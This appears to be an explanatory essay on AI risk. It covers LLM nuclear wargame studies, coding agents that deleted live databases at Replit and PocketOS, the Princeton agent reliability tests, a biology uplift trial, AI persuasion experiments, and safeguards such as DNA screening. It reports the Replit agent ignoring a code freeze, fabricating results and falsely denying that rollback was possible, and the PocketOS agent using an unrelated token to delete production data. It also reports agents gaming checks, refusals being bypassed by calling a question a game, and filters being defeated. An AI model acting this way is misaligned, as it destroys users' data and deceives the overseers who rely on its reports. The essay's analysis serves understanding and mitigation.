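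The game format can also remove a safeguard. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment with nine models and two imaginary countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike. All nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This suggests the games exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a strike to someone who asked directly. It also means a user could get around a refusal by calling the question a game.

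Prompts also matter a great deal. In one scenario, Payne told both sides that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another included the statement that "all options must be considered". His scoring gave a threat against cities its full weight only after one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which rewarded players for getting there. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change. Which country the model was advising mattered more. Averaged over all eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States.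 Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

People also escalate in wargames. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The game had 21 possible actions and no nuclear weapons. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine, so the more capable models were less like the experts.

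Human teams that had taken conciliatory steps in the first round turned aggressive in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. Because there were only 48 human teams, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. GPT-4 may therefore have been no more aggressive than the human experts, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o probably were more aggressive. The models were also poor substitutes for particular people, since telling a model that every player was a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no detectable difference to its choices.

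Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players. People trying to win under Payne's rules might well use nuclear weapons often too. His results are better evidence that behavior varies by model and situation than that models are more dangerous than generals.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The connection view suggests an obvious policy of ensuring that no machine can launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some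 commitment of this kind, the exceptions being North Korea and Israel.

American law has a similar principle. National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control* quotes a provision of the 2025 defence act stating that AI should not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the country uses nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, who helped write the provision, urged Donald Trump to get the same commitment from Xi. Xi had already joined Biden's statement, but that was a sentence in a summit readout rather than a treaty.

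Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented than the 2024 statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained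 how the agreement would work or be monitored.

Even a firm commitment would cover only the final decision. Before a leader decides, sensors must detect a possible attack, analysts must judge whether it is real, and staff must draw up options. A model could help with all of this while a human still made the decision. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

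Suppose a model combines radar, satellite images and intercepted messages into one assessment that an attack is probably under way. If the radar shows missiles and the satellites show nothing, an officer who saw both would have a reason to doubt the warning. A confident summary might leave out the disagreement, and automation bias would make the officer less likely to check for it with only minutes to decide. People averted disaster in the Cold War false alarms because they doubted the warnings, which is harder to do when a summary omits or explains away the conflicting evidence.

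The Straits Times describes two proposals from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that would cover more than the launch decision. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, because the victim might not be able to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the term for different amounts of machine autonomy.

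Neither proposal deals directly with advice. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike on a model's recommendation has kept full control of the weapons and broken none of the commitments, yet in Payne's games such threats led to further escalation more often than to retreat. Officials could at least ask a model the same question several times before relying on its answer. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Repeating the question would expose such inconsistency, but it would not identify a model that is consistently wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

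## Coding agents with access to live databases

None of the models in the nuclear games could launch a real weapon. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, often work on real systems, because an assistant that can run commands is far more useful than one that only suggests them. Two of these agents deleted companies' live databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Nobody had asked either agent to delete the data, and in the first case the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

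### The code freeze at Replit

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried it in July 2025. His project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

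The agent could reach those records because Replit gave each app only one database. In an announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that apps had until then used the same database for development and for live customer data. The agent was not supposed to change anything during the freeze, but the database still accepted its commands. The freeze was therefore only an instruction, like the medical practice's unenforced rule against deleting appointments.

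The agent's replies made things worse. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that it produced fake data, fabricated test results, and wrongly claimed that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. SaaStr's website attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation about backups. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. A more trusting user might have given up, and the false reply would then have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

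When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands. This is poor evidence of why the agent ran them, though many people read it as a confession. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and this one had also given a false answer about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. The main one gave each app separate databases for development and production, the live version that customers use. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says this was a beta feature at first. Replit also added a planning mode, in which users can discuss ideas with the agent without it changing anything. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent's sessions use the development database. For most apps, the agent can still view live data,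 but only through a read-only copy.

The separation doesn't rely on a better model. An agent that ignored the same instruction today would normally destroy only test data.

### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the service where mistakes should not affect customers.

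The agent found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. A token is a string of characters that works like a password for programs. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token was in a file unrelated to the task and was meant for changing web domains. The agent used the token to send Railway a request to delete the storage volume that held the live data, apparently as a step towards fixing something else.

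In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Someone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same request directly, the volume was deleted immediately. The request also made the backups look unavailable. Railway kept other copies elsewhere and eventually restored all the data. In the meantime, PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and its staff rebuilt what they could by hand.

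Crane and Railway each had a reason to blame the other. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model, while Abdelwahab also emphasizes how agents misinterpret their tasks. But both say that the token was too powerful and that the deletion should not have taken effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and begun delaying the deletion of backups.

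Both deletions would fall under "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe. Deviation covers harm that people can contain fairly easily.

### Least privilege

Database software makes it fairly easy to apply least privilege, the rule of granting only the access a task needs. An administrator can create one account that can only read records, another that can add them and a third that can delete them. An agent that writes a sales report gets the first account, so the database rejects the command if the agent tries to delete the sales table.

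Replit's agent should not have had write access to the live database. It needed to write to a database to build and test the app, but not to the one with the customers' records, and during the freeze it needed no write access at all.

At PocketOS, the danger came from a token's permission to delete storage volumes. Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed", because Railway also offered single-project tokens that customers could restrict to one environment, such as staging. A staging token would have stopped the deletion. But the token was meant for changing domains, and a staging token could not have changed them if they belonged to the live service. A token for the live environment could have changed them but might still have allowed the deletion, since the tokens he describes differ in how much of the account they cover, not in which operations they permit. A token that could only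 change domains would have prevented the deletion in either environment.

Least privilege has two practical weaknesses. Someone has to predict which permissions a task will need, which is harder for an agent that picks its own steps than for a program that produces the same report every night. Narrow permissions also interrupt the work, so people tend to grant broad ones. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's website made the broadest token the easiest to create.

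Sometimes the task requires the dangerous permission. An agent that clears out old customer records must be able to delete records, and it may delete the wrong ones. A delay, a backup the agent cannot reach or a person's approval then has to limit the damage.

Removing one connection would have prevented either loss, as the connection view predicts. The effect of changing the system's capabilities is less clear. At PocketOS, a program that only completed lines of code would have left the token alone, because using it meant searching files, recognising what the token was for and writing a valid request to Railway. But an agent more capable than the one involved might have checked which volume it was about to delete. The PocketOS incident was much smaller than the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it also involved a system extending its own access. The PocketOS agent was capable enough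 to do that but not capable enough to use the access safely.

### Capability and reliability in the Princeton tests

Two accidents can't show how often agents make such errors or whether better models make fewer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The group includes Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay on phishing and model safety with Kapoor. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest.

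Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data. They then calculated twelve measures in four groups.

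| Group | What the measures cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement; small models often match or beat large ones |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request | Most models already cope with faults and formats; rewording still causes trouble for some |
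| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for the tasks it gets right, and a score that combines the two | Better match with the overall success rate; mixed results at picking out individual failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Clearly fewer breaches |

The researchers designed the measures so that a higher success rate would not automatically raise them. For example, if an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome on that task is

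C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because a user can predict the result in either case. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the models' average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. One model with 27.6% accuracy scored higher for reliability (0.76) than another with 52.8% accuracy (0.73). On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's score also varied with the type of work, from 0.79 on one set of tasks to 0.89 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

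The overall score is a slightly misleading guide to accidents like the database deletions because it leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues excluded because an average could hide a rare disaster. But rule-breaking is what a database owner should worry about most, and it became much less common. The least accurate model broke a rule in about 33% of its tasks and the most accurate in about 1%. Capability did not determine the result, though, because another model with almost the same accuracy (79.0%) broke rules in about 6%.

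These breach rates are rough because another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether an agent had broken a rule, and because the airline tests included only 130 ordinary runs per model. By the rule of thumb applied to SMART's 180 flights, 130 independent runs without a breach could rule out only breach rates above about 2.3%, and five attempts at the same task are not really independent.

Rabanser and colleagues think tests of this kind would have exposed the weakness at Replit. They suggest checking whether an agent still obeys "do not delete the database" when a user words it differently. The suggestion is sensible, but their claim about Replit is a judgement in hindsight and doesn't come from testing its agent.

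Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a newsletter article about an earlier draft, that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy but not necessarily slowly. If the trend continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt the trend will continue that way, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, they think agents need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

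### Expected harm

As with military strikes, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm if people also use an agent more. The general formula is:

expected harm = number of actions × rate of serious error × harm per error

In an invented example, a company lets an agent carry out 100 actions a day on its customer records, and 1% of them are serious errors, or one a day. The company then buys a better model with an error rate of 0.1%. The staff trust it more and let it carry out 5,000 actions a day, so it makes five serious errors a day even though each action is ten times less likely to go wrong.

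The break-even point is 1,000 actions a day if each error does as much harm as before. Each error may do more harm, though, because people who trust a model with more work may also trust it with more important work. At 5,000 actions a day, even the strictest standard in the newsletter article, 99.999%, would allow one failure about every 20 days.

The formula counts only harm. In the example, the agent does 50 times as much work, and the expected harm from each action is a tenth as large. The company may reasonably prefer 5,000 completed tasks with five errors to 100 completed tasks with one error. Its customers may disagree. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS hadn't chosen the agent that disrupted their business.

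An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large loss. A thousand wrong refunds of $10 cost as much as one $10,000 deletion, but a small company can correct the refunds one by one and might not survive losing its only customer database. And if thousands of companies use the same model and an update introduces a fault, they may all have the same accident on the same day, and the host's support staff can help only a few of them.

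The formula treats its three numbers as fixed and separate, which is its most important omission for the two views. The error rate depends on the tasks people give the agent, and they tend to give better agents harder ones. Harm per error depends on what the agent can reach, which the agent may change while it works. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, where a mistaken deletion should have deleted only a test copy, but once the agent had used the token, the same mistake deleted the live database. An estimate based on the access PocketOS meant to give would have been far too low.

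The formula is still useful for comparing remedies. Replit's separate databases almost eliminate one kind of serious error. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't change the error rate but greatly reduces the harm per error. Neither remedy gets weaker as the agent performs more actions, although a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time.

### Whether better agents will catch their own mistakes

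People who expect capability to make agents safer can reply that good programmers make fewer errors and also test their work, notice when a command looks dangerous and ask before running it. If agents learn to do the same, the rate of serious error could fall much faster than the number of actions grows.

Kirgis (2025), a member of the Princeton group, presented an analysis of 2,184 recorded agent runs. Agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since tasks with checkable answers may be easier. Some agents also took shortcuts, which can let an agent pass a check without doing the work. One model came across the test's own web page in a search and found the answer there, and another put in a fixed value when it couldn't open a file.

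The fall in rule-breaking is stronger evidence. The airline agent's rules prohibited, among other things, destructive changes that the customer had not requested or confirmed, so part of the improvement came from models leaving bookings alone when they should. Newer models are also less overconfident than older ones.

However, an agent can stop before a bad command only if it recognises that that particular command is likely to be wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell them apart. The researchers asked for the ratings after each task was finished, which would be too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

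#### Malicious instructions

An attacker may also try to make an agent do damage by lying to it directly or by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it will read (prompt injection). If stronger models resisted these attacks better, more capability would protect a database against attackers as well as accidents.

The Princeton results offer limited support for the idea that more capable agents better resist manipulation. The airline rules required agents to resist customers who made emotional appeals, falsely claimed authority or threatened to complain. The most capable models from each company had the fewest breaches across all the rules, including these. But Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. Their simulated customers made requests, whereas an attacker can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works. Some models still make mistakes when requests are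 harmlessly reworded, which suggests that such a search could succeed.

An agent's low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of its error rate under attack, so it would be unwise to let it delete live data just because it had behaved well with honest users. Railway's agent prepares destructive changes and waits for a person to approve them. This protects against both mistaken and malicious commands, provided that the person reads the request and the agent has no other token that would let it bypass approval.

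## Harm through people: biological advice and persuasion

A coding agent without a token or login can't delete a database, but a chatbot with no tools is still connected to the person who reads its answers. Whether such a chatbot is harmless depends on what that person can do with the answers, which researchers have tested in a biology laboratory, and on how the answers influence the person, which researchers have tested in thousands of typed conversations.

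### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists at written tests. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. He and others wanted to know whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of a randomised trial that tested this. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field.

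From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial tested their capabilities more than their refusals. The tasks were ordinary molecular biology, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive, and together they resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included things they didn't need, but no training in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

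The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though even that difference could have been due to chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Too few people finished for the main comparison to be reliable. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To get a better estimate, they afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to well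 over a doubling. The result makes a huge effect unlikely for those models and those users, but it doesn't prove that AI gave no help.

### Hands or bad advice

The obvious reading of this result favours the connection view. The models had plenty of knowledge, but beginners had to do the lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching it. If manual skill is the obstacle, a model that knows more biology will not remove it.

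A model that acts through a person can be less effective even when the task needs no manual skill. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Those with a chatbot decided no better than those who searched online or used their own judgement. They often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, and it often mixed good recommendations with bad ones. There was a similar loss in virology. On a set of hard troubleshooting questions, recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, but novices using models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices still beat the human experts, who averaged 22% on the portions they took.

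Besides their lack of manual skill, participants were held back by bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed their conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had already complained of answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times. A beginner would follow such advice and waste a week, while an expert might have spotted the errors.

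Bad advice is a shortage of capability, so a better model can fix it without anyone changing the connection. A lack of manual skill in the people following the advice is a limit in the connection, which a better model can fix only if it can also teach. The trial measured both obstacles together, so nobody can tell from the 5.2% how much help a 2026 model would give.

Some other evidence points to a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. It also wrote that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, but this does not show how many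 more succeed because of it, which Hong and colleagues tried to measure. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on computer-based tasks and found that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy rose about three and a half times; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On long written virology answers, though, novices with models did no better than those without.

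All these results are compatible if AI helps beginners much more with planning than with carrying out the plan. Planning is part of the work, so the help is real, but a beginner who lacks the skill to follow a good plan still can't make a virus.

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and he would like a new one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which is little for the companies concerned. He also thinks such trials may underestimate what a determined person could do, since many participants were slow to learn how to use the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in important ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have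 to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### The developers' own ratings

AI companies have acted as if the risk might already be serious. In July 2025, while the trial was still under way, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology under its own safety framework. "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying extra safeguards as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards in 2025, and all three companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could help novices in this way.

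Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers substantial help with known kinds of weapon for people with basic technical training, which the company had said it couldn't rule out. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also warned that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model could save a skilled team a great deal of time on a known weapon without being able to help the team invent a new one.

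The companies made these ratings themselves, each deciding whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Outsiders supply some of the evidence. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote the virology test, and AISI does its own laboratory studies. But the companies have reasons to err in either direction, because a high rating makes a product slower and more expensive to release but may also impress investors. Even the independent trial received some of its funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

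The ratings and the trial conflict less than they seem to. A company that can't rule something out has not shown that it happens. The trial measured the average effect on students and other beginners, while a safety threshold has to allow for the rare user who is much more able or persistent than average. Anthropic's warning is about well-resourced groups, which the trial did not include. Such a group already has trained staff and a laboratory, so it is more likely to lack knowledge, which a more capable model supplies. By the bottleneck method from the opening section, a novice is limited mostly by what the model is connected to, and an expert mostly by the model itself. Righetti says that studies of expert teams are much harder to run but that researchers should start designing them now.

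### AI against expert persuaders

For biological advice to cause harm, a person has to act on it skilfully. Persuasion needs no laboratory, because its effect is to change the person's mind. Lee, who doubts that a rogue AI could take over, argued in 2023 that a program would struggle to talk people into helping it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, first version June 2026) has since compared AI with people who are good at persuasion.

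In their first three experiments, British volunteers rated their agreement with a political position, such as a policy the UK might adopt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a typed conversation with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

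The experiment was designed to test the AI against strong opponents. More than 1,100 people competed in a persuasion tournament for places in it. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

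| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won against every group, and no individual human clearly beat it. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

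The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This ability is less eerie than the "social manipulation superpower" that Bostrom feared, but it may be no less useful for deceiving people. One could remove the advantage without changing the model, by limiting the length and speed of the messages it can send through its connection to people.

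The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants had just earned a £1 bonus, and either a human canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and Claude was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p. Claude persuaded more people to give and also got larger gifts from those who did.

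### From a 21p donation to a conspiracy

These results weaken part of Lee's argument, because the AI was more persuasive than professionals when both were typing to strangers. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare it with friends or with anyone speaking face to face, the persuaders Lee had in mind, so Lee's claim about friends is still untested. They say the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts.

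The stakes were also tiny. Giving 21p of an unexpected pound to a children's charity carries no risk and needs no secrecy, whereas Lee's co-conspirator has to lie to their family for months and perhaps break the law. Nor does the result refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which concerned getting people to act against their own interest, because a small gift to a good cause barely tests that.

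The effects also faded over time, and a helper whose commitment faded in the same way would endanger the plot. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers did not detect higher donations from those who had talked to the AI than from the others.

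*Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems have "unlimited social stamina" and can continue a conversation for as long as the other person wants. We might therefore expect a long relationship to have more effect than 14 minutes of conversation, but that argument doesn't rest on measurements. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Months of contact would also give the target more time to get suspicious or mention the conversations to someone.

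Talking to more people doesn't solve the problem of secrecy either. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help with a crime, and one in 100 would report the request. An AI that asked people at random could expect about 100 reports for every helper it found. It would have to choose its targets well or hide what it was asking for.

Hiding the purpose is much easier. An AI needs the medical practice's receptionist to trust it for only a few minutes to trick them into giving up a password. The persuasion experiments are much better evidence about what an AI can do in a few minutes than in a few months, but they don't directly measure this kind of trick, since nobody in them gave up a password or did anything they would have been ashamed of.

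### Refusals, user screening and laboratory supplies

A developer cannot disconnect a chatbot from its users the way a database owner can take away an agent's login, because without users the developer has no product. The developer can instead try to make the model refuse dangerous requests or control who can make them. Governments can also control what people buy after they use the chatbot.

Refusals have the same problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described for phishing, which is that the same request can serve good and bad purposes. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many vaccine researchers. Transformer reports that AISI found filters had become much harder to defeat, but still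 found a way past those of every system it tested. Filters offer the least protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Irish Times also cites University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several of the best-known chatbots, including to design explosive devices, although the developers prohibit any use for terrorism.

User screening is meant to supply context that a model lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet people seeking access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times. Vetting a few thousand biologists is manageable, but finding attackers among everyone else is much harder. If a service had 100 million users, of whom 100 were dangerous, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one honest user in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Vetting may also fail against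 well-resourced actors, who can employ people with real credentials.

Controls on supplies take effect later, when someone needs materials, and apply no matter which model gave the advice. The most developed example is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which until recently was voluntary in the United States. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order. He has a commercial interest in making screening mandatory for his competitors, but the complaint is plausible.

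On 5 November 2026 the US government issued rules requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reporting from an article in *Science*). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Biosecurity experts quoted there welcomed the policy but noted that it does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in laboratories, and that the agency running it may not get enough money. The gap for private buyers matters because an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls on Congress to extend the rules to everyone. The policy also applies only in the United States, although Hopkins (2026),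 in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards so they can sell there.

Supply controls are the best of the three against a novice with an open-weight model, because they don't depend on the model refusing requests or the developer knowing who its users are. But growing capability can weaken them too. Gammack explains that most screening compares an order with known pathogens and toxins, and that AI is helping scientists design sequences that look less like anything in nature. Suppliers will have to improve their checks as the models improve. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND recommends several layers of control, including restricted access, screening of materials and detection of misuse.

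Persuasion has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because someone who believes a false claim may need nothing more than a phone or a vote to act on it. Developers could slow a chatbot down to human speed, which removed its advantage over the coached debaters, but customers like fast answers and a propagandist would use a model without the limit. Messaging services can verify accounts to make it harder for an AI to reach people, but that wouldn't protect the hundreds of millions of people who start conversations with chatbots themselves every week.

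## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back for what it could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic based the decision on what the model could do, regardless of what it might be connected to, but the precaution it chose was to limit who could use the model.

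### What Anthropic found and who received the model

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read, change or control what the owner meant to protect. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and code that exploits it an exploit. A vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about is a zero-day.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

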